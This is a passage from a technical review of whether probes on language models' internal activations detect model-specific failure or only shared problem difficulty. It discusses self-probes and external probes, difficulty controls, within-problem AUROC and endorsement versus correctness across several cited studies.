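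The example is extreme. If the external model's activations revealed each question's difficulty separately from that model's own chance of answering correctly, a well-trained probe would use the difficulty and ignore that chance, and the gap would disappear. Real probes probably fall between these two cases. But the argument that agreement masks private knowledge on the full test sets assumes that external probes rely on the external model's own signal. To the extent that they do, that reliance also lowers their scores on disagreements.

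In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues respond to a related objection, that disputed questions are unusual or borderline cases and that this shift might favour self-probes. They argue that the shift should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas external probes lose more. This does not answer the concern about reversed signals, because external probes would also lose more if that concern were correct. The difference is also small for Gemma on TriviaQA, where the self-probe fell by about 0.21 and the external probe by about 0.23.

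A better defence is that, for every pair of models on the factual datasets, each model's own activations predicted its failures better than the other model's did. This makes it unlikely that one model just represents questions better than the rest, since its activations would then also be better at predicting the other models' failures. The result doesn't show which model in a pair has private information. If only Gemma had a private signal, that signal would help predict Gemma's failures but interfere with predicting Llama's, which would produce a gap in both directions. But Gemma's signal could not explain a gap between Llama and Qwen2.5, so if all the gaps are real and come from private signals, at least two of the three models must have one.

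The conclusion that some language models carry private information about factual recall therefore still holds, but the gap between the self-probe and the best external probe is a poor measure of how much private information a given target model has. For Llama on TriviaQA, the layer-averaged figures imply scores of about 0.50 (chance) for the self-probe and 0.49 for the best external probe, so the lead could come entirely from the external probe being misled. For Gemma on TriviaQA at the best layer, the scores were about 0.56 and 0.48, so most of the lead comes from the self-probe doing better than chance.

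Even 0.5 is only an approximate baseline, because the effect of shared difficulty cancels out only if both models' success rates fall equally sharply as problems get harder. On MATH disagreements, the figures for Llama imply that both probes scored about 0.39, so Llama tended to fail the disputed problems that the probes rated more likely to be solved. This could happen if Llama sometimes fails easy problems, since the other model will usually get those right.

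A third model could resolve most of this. On questions where Llama and Qwen2.5 disagree, researchers could compare Llama's self-probe with a probe trained on Gemma's activations to predict whether Llama answers correctly. The choice of questions doesn't depend on whether Gemma is right, so Gemma's private signal would not be systematically misleading. Ashuach and colleagues already have the activations and answers for this test.

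Another way to control for difficulty is to compare different models' scores on the same item. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, studied models that draw a box around an object described in words. For each model, they fitted a linear map to predict the box from the hidden state just before the model writes it. They treated a large mismatch between the predicted and written boxes as a warning of error.

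Cui and colleagues then took items on which one model chose the correct object and another chose a different one. The model that erred had the larger mismatch in 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if the warning reflected only the item. They trained the map on each model's own boxes without labelling which were correct, so it could not have memorised failures. However, the warning uses the finished answer as well as the activations, and they chose this analysis after seeing their data. They also found that much of the signal came from the item rather than the model.

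### Recalling a fact and working out a solution

Facts and mathematics might differ partly because the failures arise at different times. A model that has never stored a film's release date is already bound to fail or guess when it reaches the end of the question. On a competition problem, it may understand everything and then make an algebraic slip a thousand tokens later. The two models may differ only in where they slip, and activations from before the first token of the answer can't reveal an error that arises while working out the solution.

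Ashuach and colleagues go beyond their results when they conclude that mathematical difficulty depends on the structure of the problem and not on "model-specific knowledge". The probes show only that the target's activations at the end of the question predicted its results no better than another model's did. Two models disagreed on a quarter or more of the MATH problems, so their failures were far from fully shared. A probe of activations from partway through the solution might find a difference.

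The null result on MATH is reasonably precise. Each pair has at least 2,500 disputed problems, so a layer-averaged advantage of 0.03 would probably have been visible, though an advantage of 0.01 might not have been. The GSM1K subsets are too small to support a similar claim.

A further experiment gives some idea of what the probes use. The researchers reduced each question to its named entities and nouns, put these into a sentence of the form "This text discusses...", and trained probes on the target's activations for that sentence. The labels were still the results on the original questions. This kept 54% of the probe's above-chance performance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 76% on MATH, where a word such as "eigenvalue" reveals the topic. On GSM1K, performance dropped to chance, presumably because mentioning a savings account does not indicate how many steps a calculation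 needs.

For factual questions, much of the signal is tied to the things the question mentions, and some of it may reflect how famous they are. The gap on factual questions where the models disagree suggests that fame doesn't explain all of the signal. For MATH, any model that processes the problem can pick up its topic, which helps explain why other models' activations predict failure as well as the model's own.

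### Difficulty that only language models share

The mathematical results seem to conflict with those of Lugoloobi and colleagues, whose probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures on contest problems better than students' results did. If the probe detects more than human difficulty, one might expect it to detect something about this particular model, and so to beat an external probe. But both results can hold if language models share an ordering of difficulty that people do not. To express this, one can split the shared difficulty of a problem into a human part and an extra part, c(q), that is common to language models:

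logit p(M,q) = θ(M) − b_people(q) − c(q) + δ(M,q)

A probe that detects c can predict failure better than the students' results, which reflect only b_people. But c may be just as detectable in other language models' activations, in which case the self-probe would outperform an external one only by detecting δ.

There is good evidence that c is large in mathematics. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, collected 339 problems from the South Korean college entrance exam, along with the share of exam-takers who got each one wrong. This error rate explained 27% of the variation across problems in language models' average accuracy when the models answered without extended reasoning, and 18% when they reasoned at length. Averaging over many models removes most of the variation specific to any one model, so much of the unexplained variation is likely to be difficulty that these models share with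 each other but not with exam-takers.

Some of it may have other causes. Without extended reasoning, most of the models solved fewer than 10% of the problems, which leaves little variation to explain. The exam was also partly multiple-choice, but the models had to supply the answers themselves. Park and colleagues checked whether the format mattered by looking only at problems that had never had options, and found a similar fall in accuracy from easy to hard problems.

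The spread of results among models explained much more, 79% without extended reasoning and 77% with it. But these figures are partly circular, because the spread depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that solve a problem, and p comes from the same results that the spread is supposed to predict. When Park and colleagues took the spread from the other reasoning condition, it explained between 47% and 60%. That is still well above what the students' error rates explained, although many of the same models contributed to both conditions.

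*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) avoids this circularity by splitting models into two groups. It uses scores from up to ten models in one group to predict each test item's average score in the other. Ten models were enough to track that average closely, and each added model helped less than the one before. This shows that difficulty carries over to models not used to measure it, though the comparison does not include people.

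Models also share errors in numerical estimation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Two models' average errors on each item had a correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of outliers. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also create this correlation, but removing the suspected mistakes made little difference.

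*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that language models' estimates of how difficult students find questions from four exams, including the SAT mathematics test, generally correlated more with one another than with the difficulty measured on people. Agreement among models therefore doesn't guarantee agreement with people. The estimates were about students, so they don't directly show which questions the models would get wrong.

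None of this proves that c explains the contest results. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, while Ashuach and colleagues got their main results from smaller models without extended reasoning, and on different problems. A reasoning model's activations might contain a readable pattern that predicts its own failures, even if those of the smaller models don't.

The most direct check would be to run an external probe on the AMC problems, predicting GPT-OSS-20B's failures from the activations that Lugoloobi and colleagues recorded in their Qwen models. If c is responsible, it should also beat the students' difficulty scores and come close to the self-probe's AUROC of 0.69 at the high reasoning setting. If the external probe does no better than the students' scores, the self-probe is more likely to be using something particular to GPT-OSS-20B.

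A fuller version would measure c directly. Researchers could have about ten models from different families attempt each problem many times, and estimate its difficulty from their results, without using the target's. They could then predict the target's success from the students' scores, and add the model-based difficulty, an external probe, and the self-probe in that order. If the shared-ordering explanation is right, most of the improvement over the students' scores would come from the model-based difficulty, and the self-probe would add little. Researchers should run the analysis both with and without models from the target's own family, because models from the same family could share failures that other language models do not.

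## What remains after matching or adjusting for difficulty

Ideally, researchers would have many models' answers to the same problems, so they could separate what a self-probe contributes from the difficulty that language models share. Most probing studies have answers from only a few models and a rough difficulty rating for each problem. With these, researchers can compare successes with failures on problems of similar difficulty, test whether the probe improves a prediction already based on difficulty and text features, or choose questions so that difficulty predicts the result less well. All of these controls can fail to remove some of the shared difficulty, and some also remove the model-specific failure that researchers want to find.

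### Bands of similar difficulty

The simplest control is to sort problems into bands by difficulty and compute the probe's AUROC separately in each. A probe that detected only which band a problem belongs to would score 0.5 within each band. The method assumes that problems in the same band are about equally hard, or at least that the probe can't detect which of them are harder.

Suppose a difficulty band contains equal numbers of routine and tricky problems. Every language model solves the routine ones 80% of the time and the tricky ones 20% of the time, so no model has strengths or weaknesses of its own. A probe gives all the routine problems one score and all the tricky ones a lower score. Routine problems account for 80% of the successes, and tricky ones account for 80% of the failures. A random success outranks a random failure 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and ties with it 32% of the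 time. Since ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, although the probe has no model-specific information.

If the two success rates were 60% and 40%, the AUROC would be 0.60. Narrower bands therefore help, but they leave fewer successes and failures to compare. Even narrow bands, if they are based on human ratings, can mix problems that are easy for language models with problems that are hard for them.

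*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) reports results by difficulty band for three open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model solved problems from MATH, then received its own solution and had to say whether it was correct. The "judge" score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no" at the position where the model gives this verdict. The probe is a small neural network that uses the activations of 32 attention heads at the same position. Both scores come from the same pass over the problem and solution, after the model has written the solution.

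MATH assigns each problem to one of five levels, which gives 15 groups across the three models. The groups had 419 to 1,298 problems and error rates of 3.7% to 74.8%. The probe had a higher AUROC than the judge in all 15, by 0.021 (Qwen2.5 7B at level 4) to 0.188 (Llama 3.1 8B at level 1). At level 5, the hardest, the leads were 0.045, 0.091 and 0.154. The probe's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.94 in every group.

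The probe's overall lead thus comes from more than telling level 1 problems from level 5 problems. But these results do not separate model-specific failure from difficulty. Five levels are coarse, and the example above shows that a probe can reach 0.80 within a band just by separating the band's easier problems from its harder ones. Subtracting the judge's AUROC doesn't solve this, because the judge is not a measure of difficulty. The judge also had no training on correctness labels, while the probe learned from about 7,000 labelled answers per model. The probe could have outperformed the judge by detecting differences in difficulty that had little effect on the judge's verdict.

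Gulati and Wunder give no confidence intervals for the separate levels, and they note that the groups are not independent of each model's competence. From this result they conclude only that the probe's advantage is not confined to easy problems.

They also tested how well a classifier could predict correctness from seven surface features of the solution: the numbers of characters, words, lines, digits and arithmetic symbols, the size of the final answer, and whether a certain answer marker appears. Separately, they removed the linear effect of these features from the activations before fitting the probe. The table shows AUROCs on all MATH test problems.

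| Model | Judge | Surface features only | Probe | Probe without surface features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.822 | 0.801 | 0.914 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.848 | 0.802 | 0.888 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.696 | 0.780 | 0.865 | 0.853 |

The surface features did nearly as well as the judge for two models and better than it for Llama, perhaps because harder problems tend to need longer solutions. But removing these features lowered the probe's performance by at most 0.015. Most of the probe's information was evidently not a linear function of length and the other features, though it could still have been about difficulty.

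### Adding the probe to other predictors

Instead of dividing problems into bands, a researcher can fit two models of success, one with the probe's score and one without:

logit P(correct) = α + β·d + γ·x

logit P(correct) = α + β·d + γ·x + λ·s

Here d is a difficulty rating, x is a feature of the text, and s is the probe's score. If the second model predicts new results better, the score contains information that the rating and the text feature lack. A common test uses the likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. Chance alone would rarely produce a large value.

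This nested comparison uses the full range of difficulty, but it assumes that the formula describes the effect of difficulty correctly. If success falls slowly and then sharply as difficulty rises, a linear term for d won't fit the curve, and a probe that detects only difficulty can improve the fit. A more serious assumption is that d measures shared difficulty accurately.

Suppose that a problem's true shared difficulty has a correlation of 0.6 with failure. A rating and a probe each have a correlation of 0.8 with true difficulty, and their errors are independent. The probe contains nothing but a noisy measure of difficulty. It and the rating then each have a correlation of 0.48 with failure and of 0.64 with each other. After adjustment for the rating, the probe still has a partial correlation with failure of

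(0.48 − 0.48 × 0.64) / √((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.64²)) = 0.26

The probe adds information because two noisy measurements of difficulty are better than one. With an exact rating, the partial correlation would be zero.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used a related method on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with hard problems from DeepMath and MATH. Their "confidence probe" uses activations recorded throughout the reasoning, rather than before generation, to predict whether an attempt's final answer is right. On problems not used for training, its AUROC was 0.814 for the smaller model and 0.809 for the larger.

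They then removed the linear effects of five variables from the probe's score: the length of the reasoning, the problem's difficulty, the dataset it came from, the length of the answer, and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC of the remaining score was 0.729 and 0.722. Removing these effects reduced the probe's performance above chance by just over a quarter.

The researchers removed all five variables together, so the quarter does not measure how much the probe depended on difficulty alone. What remains may also include a good deal of shared difficulty, because the difficulty variable appears to be the datasets' own rating. Li and colleagues found that DeepMath's ratings agree only weakly with difficulty for language models.

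Another feature of the method lowers the figure. The AUROC still compares attempts at problems of very different difficulty, even though the adjusted score no longer follows difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of the easy problems 90% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, and that the rates for the two halves of the hard problems are 30% and 10%. A score that shows only whether a problem is in the half solved more often has an AUROC of 0.66 within each difficulty level, but 0.60 over all the problems together. The adjusted figures of 0.729 and 0.722 could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of what the probe adds at a fixed difficulty.

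Subhnil and colleagues also ran a nested comparison with the written reasoning. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or went back a step, had an AUROC of 0.778 for the smaller model and 0.773 for the larger. The confidence probe scored about 0.04 higher, a statistically significant difference but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for a meaningful gain. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041. The activations therefore added some predictive information, but a simple classifier could make most of the prediction from the text alone.

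An adjustment can also fail when the researcher applies it to new data. Gulati and Wunder removed surface features by learning a linear map B from the features X to the activations. If the right map for a new dataset is B′, the old one leaves behind an unwanted term:

X(B′ − B)

With everything fitted on GSM8K and tested on MATH, the adjusted probes lost 0.25 to 0.41 in AUROC, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the unadjusted ones. For Llama, the adjusted probe fell to 0.45, below chance. The two datasets also differed in the models' numerical precision and the limit on answer length, so the experiment does not show that the changed map caused the extra loss.

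### Controlling for too much

Adding more controls does not always help isolate model-specific failure. For example, controlling for the model's own success rate on each problem removes δ, the model-specific term, along with b. This control is tempting because a researcher can measure the rate without any other solvers.

In the earlier example, two problems have equal shared difficulty, but the model solves one 12% of the time and the other 88%. A researcher who matches on other models' results will compare these problems and see whether the probe distinguishes them. Matching on this model's own success rate instead would put them in different bands, so the researcher would never compare them. Even a pre-generation probe that gave the exact success rate for every problem would then score 0.5 within narrow enough bands. It would also add nothing in a nested comparison with the true success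 rate. Neither result would be evidence that the probe lacks model-specific information.

Weaker forms of the same mistake are harder to notice. If the target is one of a small panel of models used to estimate difficulty, the estimate includes part of the target's δ. The length of the target's reasoning, which Subhnil and colleagues removed, is also partly a result of its state. A model may write more when it has trouble with a problem that other models solve easily, and adjusting for length would remove some of the evidence of that trouble. Adjusting for stated confidence or the probabilities of the answer's tokens has the same problem. Controls that come only from the question or from other solvers avoid it.

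Controlling for the model's own success rate does make sense when testing whether a signal concerns a particular answer and not just the model's general chance of getting the question right. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions and state its confidence. They then showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and had it answer the question again.

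Their probe uses activations at the line break just after the displayed answer, before the model has processed the request to check it. They trained the probe to predict the model's yes-or-no verdict on the answer, not whether the answer was right. They measured how reliably the model could answer each question by sampling 20 more answers and taking the share that were correct.

The baseline for the nested comparison combined this share with the model's stated confidence, its verdict and the average log-probability of its answer's tokens. Adding the probe's score raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958 for predicting whether the model would change its answer, and from 0.915 to 0.934 for predicting whether the second answer would be correct. The likelihood ratio was about 100 in each case, far more than chance would produce.

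Because the sampled success rate includes δ, a general weakness on the question is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The probe probably also detects something about the fit between the question and this particular answer. But the control is imperfect, partly because a rate estimated from 20 samples is noisy. The model also always chose the most likely token for its first answer, while the researchers drew the samples with more randomness, so the sampled rate only approximates how well the model does when it always chooses the most likely token.

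Both targets also differ from the correctness of the first answer. The test of the second answer seems to have covered all questions, including the many that the model got right and left unchanged. Among the 856 wrong answers that the model later changed, the probe predicted whether the second answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.61, while the model's stated confidence and other behaviour predicted this no better than chance.

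Kumaran and colleagues give another reason to think the signal is not a proxy for difficulty. They trained a second probe to predict the sampled success rate, and its weights were nearly perpendicular to those of the verdict probe, with a cosine similarity of 0.007. This is weaker evidence than the nested comparison, because probes with perpendicular weights can still produce related scores. For example, if two activations were always equal, a probe that used only the first and a probe that used only the second would have perpendicular weights but could produce identical scores.

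### Questions that separate difficulty from correctness

In some datasets, difficulty and correctness are almost the same thing. If a test mixes well-known facts with events after a model's training cut-off, nearly all the failures will be on recent events. A probe can then do well by detecting the year in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* addresses this with a set of 784 questions that also includes obscure facts from before the cut-off. One question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in the training data, but Qwen3-1.7B named someone else.

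Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly on 62% of the set's 143 well-known facts, 33% of its 153 obscure facts and 19.5% of its 488 facts from after the cut-off. Comparing right and wrong answers among the obscure facts alone should remove most of the difference between well-known and obscure subjects. This assumes that the obscure facts are about equally obscure. If they aren't, the category has the same problem as a coarse difficulty band.

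The study scores its pre-generation probe by how much more accurate it is than the best of four predictors that use only the question. The first uses the question's words, the second uses numerical features such as its length, the third adds the subject area to those features, and the fourth combines all of these with the category label, which roughly indicates how hard the question is.

Against this baseline, little of the correctness signal remained. The probe beat the baseline by 2.4 percentage points on all questions and by 3.0 on those from before the cut-off, but did 2.5 points worse on the obscure facts. Accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between parts of the data, so none of these differences is clearly distinguishable from zero on its own. The researcher also took the best of 29 layers, which would give the probe a small advantage even if there were no signal. But the model got only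 about 50 of the obscure questions right, too few to rule out a modest effect.

The same activations were much better at predicting a refusal. Among questions that Qwen3-1.7B did not answer correctly, the probe distinguished those it would refuse from those it would answer wrongly 7.4 points more accurately than the best baseline. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the cut-off, and among those questions alone the probe's lead was 9.6 points. After controlling for the question's content, the activations therefore still helped predict whether the model would refuse, but hardly helped predict whether it would be right.

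By contrast, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B predicted correctness 21 to 25 points better than the question-only baselines on two general question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. On PopQA, the lead was 25 points for Llama but only 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for Qwen3-4B. When the test left out refusals, 83% of Llama's lead remained, so the lead did not come mainly from predicting refusals.

The contrast shows that the margin depends on the model as well as the questions, but it does not show that the probes read model-specific failure. A predictor that uses a question's words cannot easily tell a famous name from an obscure one if neither appeared in its training data. Llama's activations may represent fame more clearly than Qwen's do, or Llama's successes may correlate more strongly with fame. Researchers could test the first possibility with an external probe that predicts Qwen's results from Llama's activations.

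A researcher can hold a question's difficulty constant by keeping the question and changing the answer. Kumaran and colleagues did this by pairing each of 1,929 TriviaQA questions with Gemma's own answer and with three wrong answers written by GPT-4o. Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, but 31% of plausible wrong answers from GPT-4o, 11% of clearly wrong ones and 2% of unrelated ones. Each question had all three GPT-4o answers, so differences between questions cannot explain the fall from 31% to 2%.

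The verdict probe, trained only on Gemma's own answers, predicted Gemma's verdicts on GPT-4o's clearly wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.84. This is good evidence that the signal depends on the answer as well as the question. It is weaker evidence about Gemma's own failures, because Gemma could answer most of these questions correctly and may have rejected GPT-4o's answers because they didn't match its own.

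### Failures that look like success

If a probe mainly used the activations to recognise problems that are too hard for the model, it should be best at catching failures on problems the model can almost never solve. Subhnil and colleagues had the model continue each wrong attempt from the start and from points along the way, usually eight times at each point. They sorted the failures into three types. In a "capability gap", at most about a tenth of the continuations from any point succeeded. In a "near miss", the model could still recover at every point they tested. In the remaining cases, which can be called lost attempts, the model could recover at first but not after some step.

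A failure counted as missed if the confidence probe's final estimate gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right. For Qwen3-8B, the probe missed 80% of capability gaps, 81% of lost attempts and 47% of near misses. The pattern was similar for Qwen3-4B, at 72%, 71% and 49%. For both models, the probe therefore missed failures on problems beyond the model much more often than near misses, whereas a good detector of difficulty would do the reverse.

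Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern. If the key is wrong, every attempt at the problem counts as a failure, including confident and correct ones, and the problem looks like a capability gap. When Subhnil and colleagues corrected some of these errors, the share of the 8B model's capability gaps that the probe missed fell only from 80% to 78%.

They also compared lost attempts with near misses after adjusting for the length of the reasoning, the position of the answer, the problem's difficulty, and the highest success rate of continuations from any point in the attempt. The probe still missed lost attempts more often than near misses, by 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 for the 4B model. This analysis controls for the model's own results, so it provides little evidence about δ. The remaining gap must come mostly from the course of the attempt. This may be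 because the model has settled on its wrong answer in a lost attempt but is still wavering in a near miss.

A second probe on the same activations reversed the order, scoring near misses above lost attempts. The researchers trained it on how often continuations from wrong attempts succeeded. The two probes also differed in other aspects of training, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal. Still, the same activations can support very different rankings of failures, and a probe trained on whether the final answer is right will not necessarily rank them by the model's remaining chance of success.

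### Correctness or endorsement

A probe may also predict correctness by detecting whether the model endorses its answer. In the main experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma said "yes" to 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A probe that recovered only this verdict would have an AUROC of 0.65 for correctness. It would probably still predict correctness after controlling for difficulty, because a model can endorse one answer and reject another on equally hard questions. But it would miss the 68% of errors that Gemma had endorsed.

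Gulati and Wunder acknowledge this ambiguity in their results. Their probe uses activations from just before the model judges its solution, and that judgement is usually correct. The probe outperformed the model's judgement in all 15 groups, which could mean that the activations contain information about correctness that the verdict leaves out, or that the probe recovers the model's belief more precisely than the probability of "yes" does.

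Only cases where the model's belief conflicts with correctness can show which of the two a probe reads. In the cases of this kind that Lu collected, correctness directions often scored wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu compared answers to the same questions, so adjusting for question difficulty could not have changed this result. To claim that a probe reads correctness, researchers would have to test it on both endorsed wrong answers and rejected right ones, as well as control for difficulty.

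## Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem

Adjusting for difficulty works only as well as the measure of difficulty. Comparing a model's successful and failed attempts at the same problem doesn't require such a measure. Pre-generation probes always score 0.5 in this comparison, so it only tests whether a probe that uses activations from the attempt itself can detect how that attempt is going.

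### What a pooled score averages over

A pooled AUROC mixes success–failure pairs from the same problem with pairs from different problems. If λ is the share from the same problem, then

pooled AUROC = λ · within + (1 − λ) · between

where "within" is the within-problem AUROC and "between" is the AUROC over pairs from different problems.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. An AI agent attempts each task ten times, solving the first task nine times and the second task once. A predictor that doesn't use the content of the attempts scores each attempt by its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second.

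The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the success is on the easier task and the failure is on the harder one, so the predictor ranks the success higher, which is correct. In one pair, the success is on the harder task and the failure is on the easier one, so the predictor ranks them incorrectly. The other 18 pairs compare attempts at the same task. These are ties, and each counts as half a correct pair, for a total of nine. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, even though the within-problem AUROC is 0.50. In the formula, λ is 0.18 and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or 0.99.

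Adding problems makes λ much smaller. With 50 problems of each kind, only 900 of the 250,000 pairs would compare attempts at the same problem. Raising the within-problem AUROC from 0.5 to 1 while the between-problem AUROC stayed the same would add less than 0.002 to the pooled AUROC. Real datasets are similar. For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) reports that 99.66% of pairs compare attempts at different problems. If a study has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero.

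A small λ does not prove that a high pooled AUROC comes from difficulty. A probe that recognised every failing attempt would also rank pairs from different problems perfectly. Information about the problem and information about the attempt both raise the between-problem AUROC, so the pooled AUROC does not show which one the probe uses.

### Four tokens into the reasoning

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* reports the best-known early result of this kind. After Qwen3-8B had written only four tokens of reasoning on problems from MATH, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the answer would be correct. The paper interprets this as the model's own assessment of its progress. But the model made only one attempt at each of the 1,500 problems, so correct attempts were always compared with incorrect attempts at different problems. The AUROC was 0.77 among easy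 problems alone and 0.72 among hard ones.

Bulut reconstructed this experiment with public data containing 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, at each of 128 MATH problems, which makes it possible to compare attempts at the same problem. Bulut recovered the activations by feeding the saved text through a compressed copy of the model. As in the original experiment, the probe was a logistic regression on the last four tokens' activations. Bulut always tested it on problems it had not been trained on. The pooled AUROC uses eight attempts per problem, while the within-problem AUROC uses all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures.

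| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

At four tokens, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849 (interval 0.735 to 0.919), close to the published 0.84. Among attempts at the same problem, it was at chance (interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it did no better at any later point. These within-problem averages give more weight to problems with more failures. Weighting by the number of pairs instead gives 0.515 at four tokens, which is also indistinguishable from chance.

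This is strong evidence that the four-token result in the reconstruction came from differences between problems. It explains less about the original study's later results, where the AUROC stayed around 0.8 until well past 100 tokens. The reconstruction's pooled AUROC had fallen to 0.59 by token 16. Bulut suggests that information about the problem fades from the latest tokens' activations as the model writes. If so, it faded much faster in the reconstruction's model than in Qwen3-8B. The reconstruction's probe was also trained on far fewer problems, which may have made it worse.

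A probe trained on many problems at once might fail to detect a weak signal about the individual attempt, because differences between problems are much larger. After seeing the main results, Bulut checked for this by subtracting each problem's average activation from all attempts at it and training a new probe. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.490 at four tokens, 0.556 at 32 tokens (interval 0.522 to 0.588), and between 0.52 and 0.54 at later positions. The activations therefore contained some information about the attempt, but very little on average.

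Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. Three of these probes had high AUROCs at four tokens (0.92, 0.84 and 0.78). The model rarely failed these three problems, which account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In the first two, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered almost without reasoning. The probe trained on other problems also detected these failures, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.86. In the third problem, the failures were of normal length, and the probe trained on other problems tended to rate them as less likely to fail than the successes. The AUROC of 0.78 for the third problem may also be partly due to chance, since the highest of the 22 AUROCs reached 0.76 in some runs with shuffled labels.

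### How far the problem alone can go

A pooled AUROC is easier to interpret when compared with that of a predictor based only on the problem. Bulut tested such a predictor on 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to 91,573 problems. It scored each answer by the share of the model's other answers to the same problem that were correct. The AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other answer. The same method reached 0.917 for Llama 3.3 70B on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Published probes that use activations from the reasoning have AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, so a predictor that uses no information from the attempt can match most of that range.

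This score estimates the model's own success rate, which depends on δ as well as b, although Bulut calls it a proxy for difficulty. The result shows that a score can reach a high pooled AUROC without any information about the attempt. It doesn't show how much of the information about the problem is specific to the model.

Bulut also ran a test with rules fixed in advance. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted 89 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty. A baseline predicted success from the problem's official level, its topic, simple text features, and which model was answering. Bulut then added 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens, such as the entropy of the model's predictions and how much its last-layer activations changed from token to token. On the held-out problems, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, and the interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167.

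That interval includes zero, but it also includes gains large enough to matter. The held-out set had only 33 attempts, 16 from Gemma and 17 from Ministral. The baseline already ranked Gemma's attempts perfectly, so the early measurements could not improve on it. They raised Ministral's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76, but 17 attempts are far too few for that to be strong evidence. The 15 measurements are also hand-chosen summaries, and a probe on the full activations could have found something they miss. This test is therefore much weaker evidence than the same-problem comparison.

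He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, found a similar drop in a wider range of models. They sampled 32 attempts per question from four open-weight models and trained probes on activations from intermediate steps of the reasoning. The average AUROC fell from 0.68 across questions to 0.55 among attempts at the same question on GSM8K, from 0.66 to 0.51 on MATH problems, and from 0.72 to 0.52 on a logic task. The drop was between 0.13 and 0.24 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K, where the AUROC fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

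They then changed what the probe learned from. For each pair of a successful and an unsuccessful attempt at the same question, with activations h⁺ and h⁻ from similar points in the reasoning, training minimises

−log sigmoid(s(h⁺) − s(h⁻))

where s is the probe's score. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as an easy question, cancels in the difference, so the probe can learn only from what distinguishes the two attempts. He and colleagues report that these probes ranked attempts within questions better than conventional ones. A conventional probe's poor score within problems is thus partly a result of its training, and does not prove that the activations lack information about the attempt.

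### When there is little to read

Even a perfect probe can have a low within-problem AUROC if the outcome is still uncertain. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and after 100 tokens half of its attempts have a 60% chance of success and the other half a 40% chance. A probe that gave the exact probability for each attempt would have an AUROC of only 0.60. If the chances were 95% and 5%, as they might be near the end of a solution, its AUROC would be 0.95. A score near 0.5 at token four may therefore mean that the attempts still have nearly equal chances of success, rather than that the probe missed a failure that was already likely.

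Bulut's other experiments suggest that the outcome is often still undecided partway through an attempt. Bulut cut attempts short at various points and had the model continue from there. At 148 of these points, some but not all of the first four continuations succeeded. After eight continuations each, 55 of the points still had between three and five successes. Each continuation could use at most 1,024 reasoning tokens, so some failed only because they reached that limit.

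Data from Subhnil and colleagues suggest the same. When the model could at first recover but later could not, the step that ended its chances usually came late. For Qwen3-4B, a probe trained to locate that step did no better in any of ten training runs than a rule that used only the length of the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, however, the confidence probe's estimate of success was lower at the decisive step than at other steps at a similar depth. The researchers detected no such dip for Qwen3-4B, which had about a tenth as many cases.

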